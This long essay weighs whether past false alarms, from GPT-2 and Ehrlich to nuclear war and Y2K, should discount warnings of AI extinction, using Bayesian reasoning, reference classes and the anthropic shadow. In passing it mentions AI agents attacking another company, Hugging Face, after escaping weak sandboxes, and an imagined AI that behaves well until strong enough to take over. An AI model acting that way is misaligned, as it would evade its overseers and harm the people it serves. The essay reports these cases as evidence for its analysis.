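Critics often say that AI companies and safety campaigners have raised false alarms before, and their usual example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. It could continue a piece of text for several paragraphs and stay roughly on the subject. OpenAI published only a small version at first, saying it was worried about malicious uses, and newspapers reported that the model might be too dangerous to release. GPT-2 was weak by later standards, and people now cite the episode as a joke.

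OpenAI warned that GPT-2 could be used to generate misleading news articles, impersonate people online, and automate abuse, spam and phishing. It did not say that the model threatened humanity. It described holding the model back as an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It then released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

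OpenAI overstated how dangerous GPT-2 was, so its warning was a false alarm about that model, though a mild one. Delaying the full release cannot be what prevented the harm, because the harm didn't follow the full release either. But the warning was roughly right about the kinds of harm language models would make possible. Criminals now use later models to write phishing messages, and websites full of machine-written news are common.

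The open letter of March 2023 asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It said that developers could not understand, predict or reliably control what they were building, but it did not predict that the next model would cause a catastrophe. It is still often called a false alarm, because no laboratory stopped, more powerful systems followed, and civilisation survived. The attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face is some support for what the letter said about developers, although LeCun blames badly designed sandboxes.

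In the fable, the boy shouts that a wolf is attacking the sheep, and the villagers can see that there is no wolf. A warning that wolves may come some day is harder to disprove, and critics can reasonably complain about that.

A few people did give dates. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about 20, wrote that humanity had at most a 30% chance of survival and that a war fought with nanotechnology would probably come before 2015. He overstated the danger, which is a fair reason to discount his confidence, though he has since disowned much of his early writing. Luu informally reviewed well-known pessimists, including Ehrlich, and found them no more accurate than the optimists. Many were too vague to score, and the rest tended to predict collapses that did not happen.

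### AI-assisted hacking

Forecasts about AI's use in hacking are specific enough to check. In February 2018, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and two dozen colleagues published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which looked about five years ahead. They expected AI to make existing kinds of attack cheaper by doing work that had required skilled people, and to make new kinds possible.

The first part of the 2018 forecast has begun to come true, somewhat late. On 24 November 2026, CyberScoop reported, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI. The attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illegally resold access to other models. The centre said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, so its report doesn't support the second part of the forecast, which predicted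 new kinds of attack.

This makes the people who warned of AI-assisted hacking right about a real harm, but it doesn't confirm the separate forecast of extinction. It also shows that damage depends on more than capability. The centre said that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks it had seen. Somebody who had predicted in 2018 exactly how well the models of 2026 could hack would still have needed to estimate how many organisations would fail to install updates in order to forecast the damage.

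## Theory: what a record of false alarms implies about a new warning

To get from a record of past alarms to a probability for a new one, a person needs a rule for learning from evidence. The standard rule is Bayes' theorem, which for an alarm looks like this:

P(danger | alarm) = P(alarm | danger) × P(danger) ÷ P(alarm)

The vertical bar means "given". P(danger) is the probability that something is dangerous before anyone raises the alarm about it. P(alarm | danger) is the share of dangerous things that experts raise the alarm about, and P(alarm) is the share of all things, dangerous or harmless, that they raise the alarm about.

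### Why a mostly false alarm is still evidence

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 of 1,000 new technologies and trends (5%) are dangerous. Experts raise the alarm about 90% of the dangerous ones and 30% of the harmless ones.

1. Alarms about dangerous things: 50 × 0.9 = 45.
2. Alarms about harmless things: 950 × 0.3 = 285.
3. All alarms: 45 + 285 = 330.
4. Share of alarms with a real danger behind them: 45 ÷ 330 = 13.6%.

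About six in every seven alarms are false, but someone who hears an alarm should still raise the probability of danger from 5% to about 14%. If there is no alarm, the probability should fall to about 0.7%, because only 5 of the 670 things that nobody warned about are dangerous.

The effect an alarm should have on the odds of danger depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the alarm if the danger is real divided by its probability if the danger is not. Here the ratio is 90% ÷ 30%, or 3, so the alarm raises the odds of danger from 1:19 to 3:19. If experts raised the alarm about everything, the ratio would be 1 and an alarm would not change the odds.

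An alarm would be reassuring only if the ratio were below 1, meaning that experts warn about a smaller share of dangerous things than of harmless ones. Some people think this is the case, because many predicted disasters never come and many real ones surprise everybody. If experts warned about only 10% of the dangerous things in the example, an alarm would lower the probability of danger from 5% to 1.7%. But a list of false alarms can't show that the ratio is below 1, because it leaves out the disasters nobody predicted and the harmless things nobody feared.

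So even if most alarms are false, a new one can still be a reason to worry. People who cite the record still have a point, because a 14% chance is far from probable. They can also fairly object to counting the experts' alarm twice. Someone who starts from the share of past alarms that came true has already allowed for that alarm, and shouldn't raise the figure again because of it.

Facts about the particular case can quickly outweigh the record. New evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would raise the 14% to 39%, and new evidence with a ratio of 1/4 would lower it to 4%. But the evidence has to be new. Hinton and Bengio have followed each other's work for decades, so a warning from both is weaker evidence than two independent warnings.

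### No true alarms in 26

The sceptics' best record is the list of 26 alarms on which Green and Armstrong found no accurate forecast. Even if we accept that record, an observed rate of zero true alarms doesn't make the next alarm certain to be false, just as driving to work 26 times without crashing doesn't show that crashes are impossible.

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. After s successes in n trials, the probability that the next trial succeeds is:

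(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

After 26 false alarms and no true ones, Laplace's rule puts the chance that the next alarm is true at 1 in 28, or about 3.6%. The rule starts by treating every possible rate of true alarms, from 0% to 100%, as equally likely. If the rate is r, the chance of 26 false alarms in a row is (1 − r)^26, which is tiny unless r is small. Averaging the possible rates, each weighted by that chance, gives 1 in 28.

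The highest rate of real alarms that fits the record reasonably well is the one at which 26 false alarms in a row would happen only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − r)^26 = 0.05 gives 10.9%. If the rate were 5%, such a run would happen about a quarter of the time, so the record can't rule out that one alarm in twenty is real.

Statisticians often use a different starting point, the Jeffreys prior, which gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100% and cuts the estimate from 3.6% to 1.9%. How the cases are coded matters much more. If the seven disputed alarms on the list, such as radon and ozone, are counted as real dangers, Laplace's rule gives 29%. For Mazur's sample, in which 18 of 31 warnings were valid, it gives 58%.

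The rule also assumes that the 26 alarms and the AI warning are the same kind of thing. Only about four of the 26 concerned something that might have brought down a civilisation. With no true alarms in four, the rule gives 17%, and the 95% limit rises to 53%. The estimate is higher because so few cases leave it closer to the 50% that Laplace's rule assumes before any evidence, not because warnings about civilisation are more reliable.

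Finally, the rule assumes that the rate stays the same over time. *Memetic Judo #1*, a 2023 post on the forum LessWrong about answering people who dismiss "doomsday prophets", borrows an argument against this assumption from the AI safety campaigner Connor Leahy. The most harm that one technology can do, its "blast radius", has grown from the club to gunpowder to the nuclear arsenal, so a record from weaker technologies may understate the danger from stronger ones. This is a good reason to doubt that the rate is constant, but it doesn't show how to calculate the new rate.

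The blogger Scott Alexander imagines somebody taking ever larger doses of an untested drug. A friend warns that 100 milligrams may be unsafe, then 250, then 500, and each time nothing happens. The user concludes that the friend is a fraud, takes 1,000 milligrams and dies. Each warning was about a danger that grew with the dose, so the three false alarms were not independent failures. Warnings about successive AI models are similar if the danger grows with capability, which is disputed.

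### Deciding what to do about a small probability

Even if 3.6% were exactly right, whether to act would also depend on how the harm compares with the burden of the precaution. Suppose a precaution would halve the danger. On average it would prevent 1/28 × 1/2, or 1/56, of the harm, so it is worth taking if the harm is more than 56 times as great as the burden. Replacing a food colouring might easily pass that test, but closing an industry to prevent a few illnesses would not.

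Human extinction would be so great a harm that nearly any precaution against it seems worthwhile. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) see this as a reason for suspicion in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They point out that with billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk seems to justify drastic measures such as stopping AI development. They compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a minute chance of eternal punishment outweighs everything else.

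The comparison is a good objection to the view that the size of a disaster makes its probability irrelevant. It is a weaker objection to worrying about a probability of several percent, since people routinely insure their homes against smaller risks. But precautions can also do harm, as cutting off American food aid to India, which Ehrlich wanted, would certainly have done for no real benefit.

Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk from AI is negligible. Aryeh Englander, a reader, asked whether the policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. That seems right, and meeting both conditions is much harder than meeting either one alone.

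### The reference class problem

The probability of an event can change with the class it is put in. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that this affects nearly everyone who uses probabilities. He argues that all the main accounts of probability have a version of the problem, though philosophers had usually treated it as a difficulty for frequentists, who define probability as how often something happens in a class of cases. For example, someone who treats a probability of 5% as only a personal degree of belief still has to decide which frequencies that belief should follow.

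Hájek proposes treating every probability as conditional, so an alarm has a probability of being true only given that it belongs to a certain class. He concedes that this doesn't settle which class to use in practice.

How much past false alarms count against the AI warning can depend on which past predictions it is compared with. The political scientist Ryan Briggs compared it to predictions that the world will end or that superhuman beings will overturn it. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* recounts his point that there have been many such predictions and that, as far as anyone knows, all of them have failed. Most were religious. In a section of *Memetic Judo #1*, Will Petillo counts only doomsday claims that many relevant experts supported. Of the four he lists, he calls Malthus's prediction of famine false and the ozone hole, climate change and nuclear war real.

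Briggs's class gives a rate near zero and Petillo's gives three out of four. Petillo admits he was working from memory. He also calls these cases "actual threats to human existence", which is too strong for ozone and probably for climate change. Other people put AI in the class of more intelligent creatures arriving among less intelligent ones, and conclude that disaster is the normal outcome. Regulars in these debates call the exchange "reference class tennis", because each side can always respond with another class.

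The philosopher Hans Reichenbach suggested using the narrowest class for which there are reliable statistics. This works well for car insurers, who can narrow "drivers" to "drivers under 25 in Leeds" and still have thousands of cases. For AI, narrowing the class soon leaves too few cases for reliable statistics. The narrowest useful class might be warnings from leading scientists that their own field could end civilisation. The obvious examples are nuclear physicists' warnings about the bomb after 1945, and nobody yet knows whether to call those false, heeded or early.

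Large data sets don't remove the difficulty. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem At Scale in Machine Learning*, distinguish estimating one individual probability from making many such predictions at once. Scale helps with the second task. An insurer with a million customers can compare its predictions with the claims that come in and correct the classes that give inaccurate predictions. A person judging whether AI will cause extinction has only one case and no outcomes to check the estimate against.

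### What people mean by "the outside view"

People who rely on past alarms often say they are taking the outside view. The term comes from research on planning, in which people predicted a project's duration more accurately by looking at similar finished projects than by thinking through the details of their own. Daniel Kokotajlo, the forecaster behind *AI 2027*, was once enthusiastic about this method, but in *Taboo “Outside View”* (2021) he proposes that people stop using the phrase.

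He had noticed people using "outside view" for at least seven other things, including extending a trend, deferring to a crowd, correcting for a suspected bias and finding an idea too weird. He guessed that only about 20% of uses involved a reference class. The evidence that reference classes improve forecasts therefore makes hunches described this way seem more reliable than they are. When somebody says that AI doom is unlikely "on the outside view", it is worth asking whether they have a list of cases in mind or only feel that the idea sounds like science fiction.

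Kokotajlo treats analogy as a reference class with lower standards, since the sample can be small and the similarities weak. By that measure Green and Armstrong at least attempted a reference class, because they searched for cases and applied a fixed rule to them. Someone who dismisses Hinton by citing Ehrlich, or LeCun by citing Newcomb, is using an analogy.

Some readers defended the phrase "outside view". One said that remembering to take the outside view had often improved their predictions, and that misuse of a word is a poor reason to ban it. Another found the phrase useful for distinguishing reasoning based on patterns (outside) from reasoning about mechanisms (inside), without assuming either is better. Kokotajlo agreed that a milder version of his advice, to say more exactly what one means, was very sensible, but he stood by the stronger version. The milder version is enough to deal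 with most of the misuse he describes.

### Whether AI extinction has any reference class

Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that we can't use any past cases to estimate the probability of extinction from AI. People have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths, but they say we can't infer from any of these whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

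Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an event's uniqueness is a matter of degree. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose research identified the superforecasters, has argued that even an apparently unique event can belong to a class. Greece leaving the euro would have been the first exit of its kind, but it would also have been another failed negotiation or broken international agreement. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that extinction from AI is much further from any precedent than a Greek exit was.

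A forecaster without past cases could still rely on a good theory. For asteroids, scientists have both. They estimate how often large impacts happen from thousands of recorded small ones, and they use data from nuclear tests to help calculate how big an impact would throw up enough dust to ruin the world's harvests. AI has no comparable theory, so Narayanan and Kapoor regard the published probabilities as guesses. In the 2022 extinction tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it too close to zero to see on the chart.

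A thought experiment in their essay shows that we can't tell from a good track record whose guess to trust. Two forecasters know the true probability of every event they are asked about, but one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster will overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. Yet the habit affects only about one forecast in a hundred, and lowers the forecaster's score very little when it does. To be 95% sure of the better forecaster coming out ahead would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with one common scoring method, and about a trillion with another.

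Narayanan and Kapoor direct this argument at people who give high estimates, because they think those who want to restrict AI should bear the burden of proof. But if past cases can't support an estimate of 10%, they also can't support 0.01%, the 3.6% from Laplace's rule, or Briggs's near-zero estimate. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. Englander objected that this is a confident claim for people who think the risk can't be estimated, and it is hard to see how they could answer that objection without making their own estimate.

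Another reader pointed out that it isn't clear what the probability should be conditional on. For an asteroid, we can sensibly ask how likely a disaster is if people do nothing. For the climate, doing nothing can mean burning fuel as usual. But AI companies try to make their products controllable because customers want that, so AI development without safety work is not an obvious baseline. This will make it unusually hard to say afterwards whether the alarm was false or whether people prevented a disaster by heeding it.

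### Survivorship and the anthropic shadow

If a prediction of human extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it, so any list of past such predictions will contain only failed ones, however dangerous the world is.

Whether this makes the list worthless depends on how the survivors came to be in the sample. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, imagines a researcher who seeks out ten people aged 100 who eat a Mediterranean diet, and notes that none has died of a heart attack. That is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher would have found living centenarians whether or not the diet prevents heart attacks. If the researcher had picked ten young people on the diet at random and all had reached 100, it would be excellent evidence. The value of the list depends on which case human history resembles.

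*Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) takes the first view, arguing that people systematically underestimate the rate of catastrophes that tend to destroy observers. Suppose a supervolcano erupts in half of all periods, and life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. In any one period there is a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that life survives. In the histories that still have observers, eruptions therefore occur in only 5 out of every 55 periods, or 9%. The true rate is 5.5 times as high, because observers never see the histories in which life died out, which are the "shadow" of the title.

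Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, accepts the arithmetic but objects that it starts from the true rate, which the survivors don't know. They have to work backwards from their record. Suppose the record covers 11 periods and has one eruption, and that the true rate is either 50% or 9%:

| Evidence | Probability if the rate is 50% | Probability if the rate is 9% | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life survived all 11 periods | 0.14% | 39% | Favours 9% by a factor of 281 |
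| The one eruption came when it did, given that life survived | 3.5% | 0.9% | Favours 50% by a factor of 3.9 |
| Both together | 0.005% | 0.35% | Favours 9% by a factor of 72 |

The shadow argument uses the middle row and leaves out the top one. Survival is strong evidence that eruptions are rare, and it outweighs the effect that worried Ćirković and colleagues. The final factor of 72 is the same factor an ordinary coin would give after landing heads once in 11 flips. So the survivors can use the rate in their record, as they would with the coin.

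Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, reached much the same conclusion earlier and tested it with Russian roulette. A player picks at random between a gun that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000. The player pulls the trigger, survives and has to play again. Someone who thinks survival is no evidence of which gun they hold would swap guns for a trivial reward, and would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of living through both rounds. A player who always keeps the same gun has about a 50% chance.

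Crisford could rescue the anthropic shadow only by assuming that there are very many inhabited planets and that people should compare themselves only with observers at the same point in their own planet's history. There is no obvious reason to choose that group over any other, so this argument also faces the reference class problem. Jonas Moss, a reader, objected that a proper analysis must account for nobody observing the dead worlds, but later withdrew the argument. The critics seem to have the better case, although philosophers still disagree about the underlying puzzles.

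If they are right, survival is evidence about dangers that people have faced for a long time. In 2019 Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall calculated that humans were about a million times more likely to survive their roughly 200,000 years if the natural extinction risk is 1 in 100 million a year than if it is 7 in 100,000. They worried that survivorship might distort such estimates, but Thomas argues that the figure needs no correction. Rode and Fischbeck's 48 failed predictions of apocalypse also count against the people who make such forecasts.

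Humanity's survival so far is very weak evidence about AI risk because the exposure has been short. ChatGPT came out four years ago. If AI had carried a 1% risk of extinction in each of those years, humanity would have had a 96% chance of surviving them, compared with 100% if the risk had been zero. The likelihood ratio is therefore only 1.04, and it is even closer to 1 for people who think the danger comes from systems nobody has built yet.

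Disasters that fall short of extinction, such as small asteroid impacts, are more informative because they leave witnesses. If some danger often came close to wiping people out, there should be many occasions when it killed a tenth of them. For AI, the attack on Hugging Face and similar incidents might provide this kind of evidence, if a large disaster would have the same causes. Some people who fear a takeover expect an AI to behave well until it is strong enough to win, in which case small disasters would give little warning. Sceptics can reasonably complain that this also makes the fear very hard to test.

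### The coffeepocalypse

Alexander's 2024 essay on past alarms began with a Twitter thread about people who once feared coffee. Its moral was that AI would turn out to be safe too. Alexander called this the "coffeepocalypse" argument and parodied it by arguing that somebody once wrongly thought halibut were not fish, so AI is a kind of fish. He then looked for an interpretation that would make sense of the original argument.

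On one reading, the coffee example is an existence proof that people can worry for nothing. This refutes only someone who is 100% certain that AI is dangerous, and few people are. Alexander doubts that it should even make anyone humbler, since a person who is confident of losing the lottery has no reason to reconsider on hearing that somebody else once won.

The coffee example might instead be meant to remind people of a longer list of panics, such as those over marijuana and violent video games. But people can just as easily list dangers that too few worried about until they had done great harm, such as tobacco, leaded petrol and the opioid OxyContin. To use the reminder properly, a speaker would have to show that needless panics are more common than ignored dangers. Alexander admits that hardly anyone does this for any argument, and that insisting on it would rule out more than 90% of discourse.

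A third reading treats the coffee example as one item in a sample. Alexander compares this to arguing that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. The tanks are slight evidence if the speaker picked an aspect of the war at random, but almost no evidence if the speaker went looking for Russian advantages, because any large army is better than its opponent at something.

Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that 50% or 90% of alarms are false. If one alarm drawn at random turns out to be false, the likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.5, or 1.8, and by Bayes' theorem the listener should raise the probability of the 90% figure from 50% to 64%. But someone who set out to find a false alarm would have found one in either case, so the ratio is 1 and the probability should stay at 50%.

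Alexander then noticed that he had once enjoyed an argument of the same form. Stuart Russell tells a story about Rutherford, who dismissed atomic power a day before Szilard thought of the chain reaction. Alexander had found it a helpful warning against being too sure that superintelligence is impossible. The argument is that people were wrong to call one thing impossible, so they may be wrong about another. Supporting it would require evidence that mistaken claims of impossibility outnumber correct ones, and Alexander mentions that people were right to call perpetual motion impossible. He ended by saying that he still did not understand what people who use the coffee argument are thinking.

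Several of his readers thought they did understand. One proposed that the real rule is about motive, and that most threats don't materialise when the person describing them stands to gain from being believed, like a travelling salesman who frightens customers into buying lightning rods. This is a better reference class than "things people worried about", because the motive explains why the alarms would be false. The concern about motive applies more to AI companies than to academics, and as much to companies that play down a danger as to those that play one up.

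Alexander had written that many prophecies of mass death came true, and named the Black Death, the Second World War and AIDS. In another reply, a reader described an acquaintance who would answer that nobody predicted these early enough for the predictions to count as long-term forecasts. This objection is strong for the plague and AIDS, because a disaster that nobody foresaw is not evidence that people who predict disasters are reliable.

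The best reply starts from the old complaint that young people are getting worse, which is often traced back to Plato through a fake quotation. If every generation makes the same complaint in the same words, people probably make it whatever the young are like, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1. A long run of similar alarms can likewise be good evidence that something other than danger sets them off.

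A warning about AI is stronger evidence of danger if the people who give it are responding to events than if they would give it regardless. Some fear of thinking machines is much older than computers and would exist whatever engineers built. But Hinton worked on neural networks for decades before he began warning the public in 2023, and he has said that the abilities of recent systems changed his mind.

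Other people defend base rates as protection against clever arguments. Most claims that the world is about to end come from cranks or swindlers, and someone who gave each one a fair hearing would have little time for anything else and might well be talked into something foolish. One commenter on *Memetic Judo #1* applied similar reasoning to the machines themselves. New machines usually break when first run at full power, and their promoters usually overpromise, so he thought an AI was unlikely to defeat all of humanity without a fault. He accepted that it could happen, but asked how anyone could be 90% sure of it.

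This is a sensible way for somebody with ten minutes to decide which arguments to examine, but it has little force once they have examined them. A government deciding whether to regulate AI has time to look at the incident logs.

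## The comparison in public argument about AI, 2023 to 2026

Most people encounter these arguments in newsletters and social media posts, without any formal Bayesian analysis. Since 2023, several writers have argued at length that warnings about AI resemble earlier warnings that proved wrong. Politicians and company heads also make the comparison, usually in a single sentence and sometimes to argue for more caution.

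### Yudkowsky as a second Ehrlich

In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* magazine that if anyone built a superhumanly smart AI, everybody on Earth would most likely die. Pessimists Archive's *Is AI Fear this Century's Overpopulation Scare?* (2023), a reply from the same week, opens with the sentence "Sometime in the next 15 years, the end will come". The sentence is Ehrlich's, from over fifty years earlier, though a reader might take it for Yudkowsky's.

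In an essay, Pessimists Archive calls Ehrlich and Yudkowsky fatalists who are too invested in their predictions to question them. It also warns about what happens when serious people believe such predictions. It blames Ehrlich's ideas for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China, and points out that Yudkowsky wanted governments to track every graphics chip sold and destroy rogue data centres by airstrike.

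The charge of fatalism fits Ehrlich better than Yudkowsky. Ehrlich wrote that no crash programme could prevent the famines, while Yudkowsky called for a worldwide shutdown because he thought it might save people. But the worry about drastic measures applies to both. If Yudkowsky is wrong about AI, bombing a data centre could start a needless war.

The essay also disputes Yudkowsky's comparison of people fighting a rogue AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against Stockfish 15, a very strong program. It argues that chess has fixed rules and is easy to simulate, so a program can practise against itself millions of times, and that the real world is nothing like this. A reader replied under the essay that this explains why machines mastered chess first, but doesn't show that they will never master anything messier. Progress since 2023 supports the reader's point. Still, an AI trying to defeat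 humanity could not rehearse the whole fight a million times, as a chess program can rehearse a game.

The essay's best question comes from Stewart Brand, a former supporter of Ehrlich, who asked how many years must pass without the world ending before a forecaster admits the reasoning was wrong. Pessimists Archive predicts that Yudkowsky will never name a date. He came close when he said that children conceived in 2022 had "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten. Those children will reach kindergarten around 2028, but their survival would not refute him because "a fair chance" is too vague.

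Valentine (2025) did propose a date. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a post on LessWrong, the forum Yudkowsky founded, suggested that people should seriously reconsider their focus on doom if 2028 felt basically like June 2025. Valentine compared this to a stop-loss order, an instruction to sell a share if its price falls to a set level, and worried that people would keep saying every year that human-level AI was about to arrive.

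Valentine's proposal is good, but its condition for reconsidering already looks unlikely to be met. Since June 2025, AI has solved a Millennium Prize problem, and OpenAI's agents have attacked another company. The test is also mainly about whether powerful AI is near. If AI keeps improving quickly and people keep it under control, 2028 will feel very different from 2025, so under the test, people who predicted doom will have no reason to reconsider.

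### Wars that did not end civilisation

In *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism*, the political scientist John Mueller (2026) takes his precedents from war. He quotes H. G. Wells's statement in the 1940s that the end of all life was close and "cannot be evaded". In 1979 Hans Morgenthau, a leading scholar of international relations, wrote that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards nuclear war and that he did not believe anything could prevent it. Mueller argues that when the Cold War ended peacefully, alarmists turned to the rise of Japan, then to China, then to terrorism, and finally to AI.

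One of his examples is stronger than he makes it sound. He quotes a British prime minister's warning that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, and connects it with chemical weapons, which armies hardly used in the Second World War. The warning came from Stanley Baldwin in 1932, and the longer extract in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* shows that Baldwin meant aircraft. Bombers later destroyed much of London, Dresden and Tokyo. Baldwin was right about how destructive they would be, but civilisation survived, and the predictions of climate apocalypse were wrong in the same way.

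The nuclear predictions are harder to judge. Morgenthau was too certain, but nobody knows how close the world came to the war he expected, or how much fear of that war helped prevent it. Mueller agrees with a *New York Times* editorial that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". By that reasoning, some of his own examples would be warnings that society heeded.

Mueller calls today's forecasters "more cagey" than Morgenthau. A forecaster who gives a 10% chance of extinction within a decade, as Hubinger did, can claim to have been "90 percent right" if everyone is still here in 2036. The complaint is fair, because a safe decade is only weak evidence against such a forecast. A listener who starts out thinking the risk is equally likely to be 10% or zero should, after that decade, lower the probability of the 10% figure only from 50% to about 47%.

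But such forecasts can be scored as a group, even though a single one can't. If twenty unrelated alarms each carried a 10% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be 88%. Twenty safe outcomes would therefore be some evidence that the forecasters had exaggerated the risk. If the predicted disaster were extinction, though, nobody would be left to record it.

James Lewis makes a broader version of the argument in *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a paper for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong, including those over famine, peak oil and the energy crisis. His one exception is nuclear weapons, which he considers the only technology ever built that could cause an existential catastrophe. He therefore accepts that a technology can be this dangerous, which leaves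 the dispute over whether AI is a second case.

Lewis also counts as a failure a 2019 forecast of a pandemic that would quickly cause tens of millions of deaths, because COVID-19 killed 7 million. But that figure includes only the deaths that countries reported. The World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, and some later estimates for the whole pandemic exceed 20 million, so the forecast was at least roughly right. Anyone who relies on Lewis's list has to check the entries, as Gelman did with radon.

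### The life cycle of an apocalypse

Ben Landau-Taylor, who wrote the Palladium essay in April 2026, tries to explain why there have been so many of these predictions. He describes a common sequence:

1. Intellectuals describe something that would destroy civilisation if it went far enough. Usually their reasoning is sound within its assumptions.
2. Some of them paint a vivid picture of how it could happen within a decade or two. The assumptions are looser, though careful authors state them.
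3. Activists, journalists and novelists spread the story and drop the caveats.
4. After twenty or thirty years without an apocalypse, people lose interest. Usually nobody has refuted the argument.

By his account, this habit is fairly recent. He finds no popular fear of technological doom during the early Industrial Revolution. In the 1860s intellectuals worried that Britain's coal would run out and industry would collapse, but the public hardly noticed. The first popular fear of this kind came right after the First World War, when people reasoned, correctly, that weapons would become still more destructive.

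This history weakens the suggestion that people always predict disaster, whatever is happening, because the first big wave of fear followed an event that gave good reason to be afraid. Landau-Taylor thinks the public has since acquired a taste for stories of disaster, which may also be true.

Landau-Taylor sets a very demanding standard for a correct prediction. He treats the fears of the 1930s as exaggerated because the Second World War killed about 7% of Europe's population, much like the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century, and civilisation recovered both times. But someone who ignored Baldwin for that reason would have been badly unprepared for 1940. Landau-Taylor also credits industry with solving pollution, but he notes that most wealthy countries made companies install the scrubbers and safer landfills, so the warnings about pollution seem to have been heeded.

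The main fault Landau-Taylor finds in all these alarms is a leap from "possible in principle" to "happening soon". With AI, he thinks the charts and surveys hide that a group of experts simply feel it will be soon. This criticism was stronger when he made it than it is now. Todd's collection of forecasts shows that most people underestimated how fast AI would improve, and the AI Futures Project has since had to move its predicted dates earlier. Landau-Taylor's criticism is stronger when applied to the next leap, from powerful AI to extinction, because there is no comparable forecasting record for it.

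If people lose interest in a predicted apocalypse after twenty or thirty years, as in the fourth step, and that period began for AI with ChatGPT in 2022, the public will lose interest between about 2042 and 2052 even if the danger is still growing. Loss of interest is poor evidence that a danger has passed, since few people now worry about nuclear weapons although thousands remain.

Landau-Taylor doesn't claim that his pattern refutes the AI warning. He concludes that each prediction should be judged on its technical merits, and that readers should insist on a complete argument that doesn't gloss over any critical step.

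### Pinker and Alexander

The longest exchange between a sceptic and a believer began on 20 September 2026, when Scott Alexander challenged the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate. Pinker had been comparing AI with past alarms for years. In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, he put annihilation by AI among the threats that struck him as "the 21st-century version of the Y2K bug". But he considered climate change and nuclear war real and unsolved, and the ozone hole a global problem the world had dealt with.

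One of his two reasons for grouping AI with Y2K was that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. Evolution gave humans both, but engineers can design an intelligent machine without that desire. A common reply is that an AI might seek money, computers and freedom from interruption even if it didn't love power, because they are useful for almost any goal. This is roughly what Hinton fears.

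The other reason was that the stories require absurd combinations of brilliance and stupidity. Engineers would have to be clever enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the world untested. The AI would have to be clever enough to rewire brains, yet cause havoc by misunderstanding its instructions. The point about the AI doesn't address the usual fear today, which is that it would understand what people wanted and do something else. The point about engineers was more convincing in 2018 than it is after the attack on Hugging Face, even if LeCun is right that careless design explains what happened.

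The essay is more persuasive about the harm that responses to false alarms can do. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 partly because its leaders feared that waiting for proof of a nuclear programme might lead to a nuclear attack. Pinker argues that fear of a nonexistent Soviet lead in missiles set off an arms race in the 1960s. These examples are a strong argument against airstrikes on data centres, but not against testing AI models before release.

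Pinker also fears that talk of doom makes people give up. He cites a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. Among respondents who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, most agreed that the future looked so grim that they had to focus on looking after themselves and their loved ones. This doesn't show that gloomy forecasts caused that attitude, since people who already held it may have been readier to believe the forecasts.

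In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), Pinker declined to debate, saying that debates reward clever put-downs and that an audience vote is no way to find the truth. He stood by his view that most doom scenarios are "preposterous", beginning with the AI that turns human bodies into paperclips, but said he was attacking ideas, not people.

In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander (2026) first answered Pinker's argument about intelligence. Pinker had objected to treating intelligence as a quantity that rises from animals to people to all-knowing machines. He argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observing it and doing experiments.

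Alexander replied that GPT-6 is obviously more intelligent than GPT-3 in the everyday sense of the word, which was the only sense he needed. He said that later models will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has a good argument that the improvement will stop just short of human level. He added that psychologists have found a general factor of ability in people, rats, primates and birds, meaning that those that do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Similarly, the AI models that translate best also tend to be best at poetry and forecasting.

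He also went through Pinker's record. In 2022 the two had disagreed about whether larger models would overcome failures such as being unable to add one trophy to two. In 2023 Pinker said of chatbots, "I doubt it will improve exponentially". GPT-4 could add the trophies, and an internal OpenAI model has since solved the Navier-Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems.

Alexander clearly has the better argument on whether AI would keep improving, but his answer to Pinker's claim about experiments is weaker. A model can prove a theorem by computation alone, but to design a working weapon or run an economy it would have to find out how the world responds. That would slow a takeover and give people more chances to notice it, though AI agents can also run experiments or pay people to run them.

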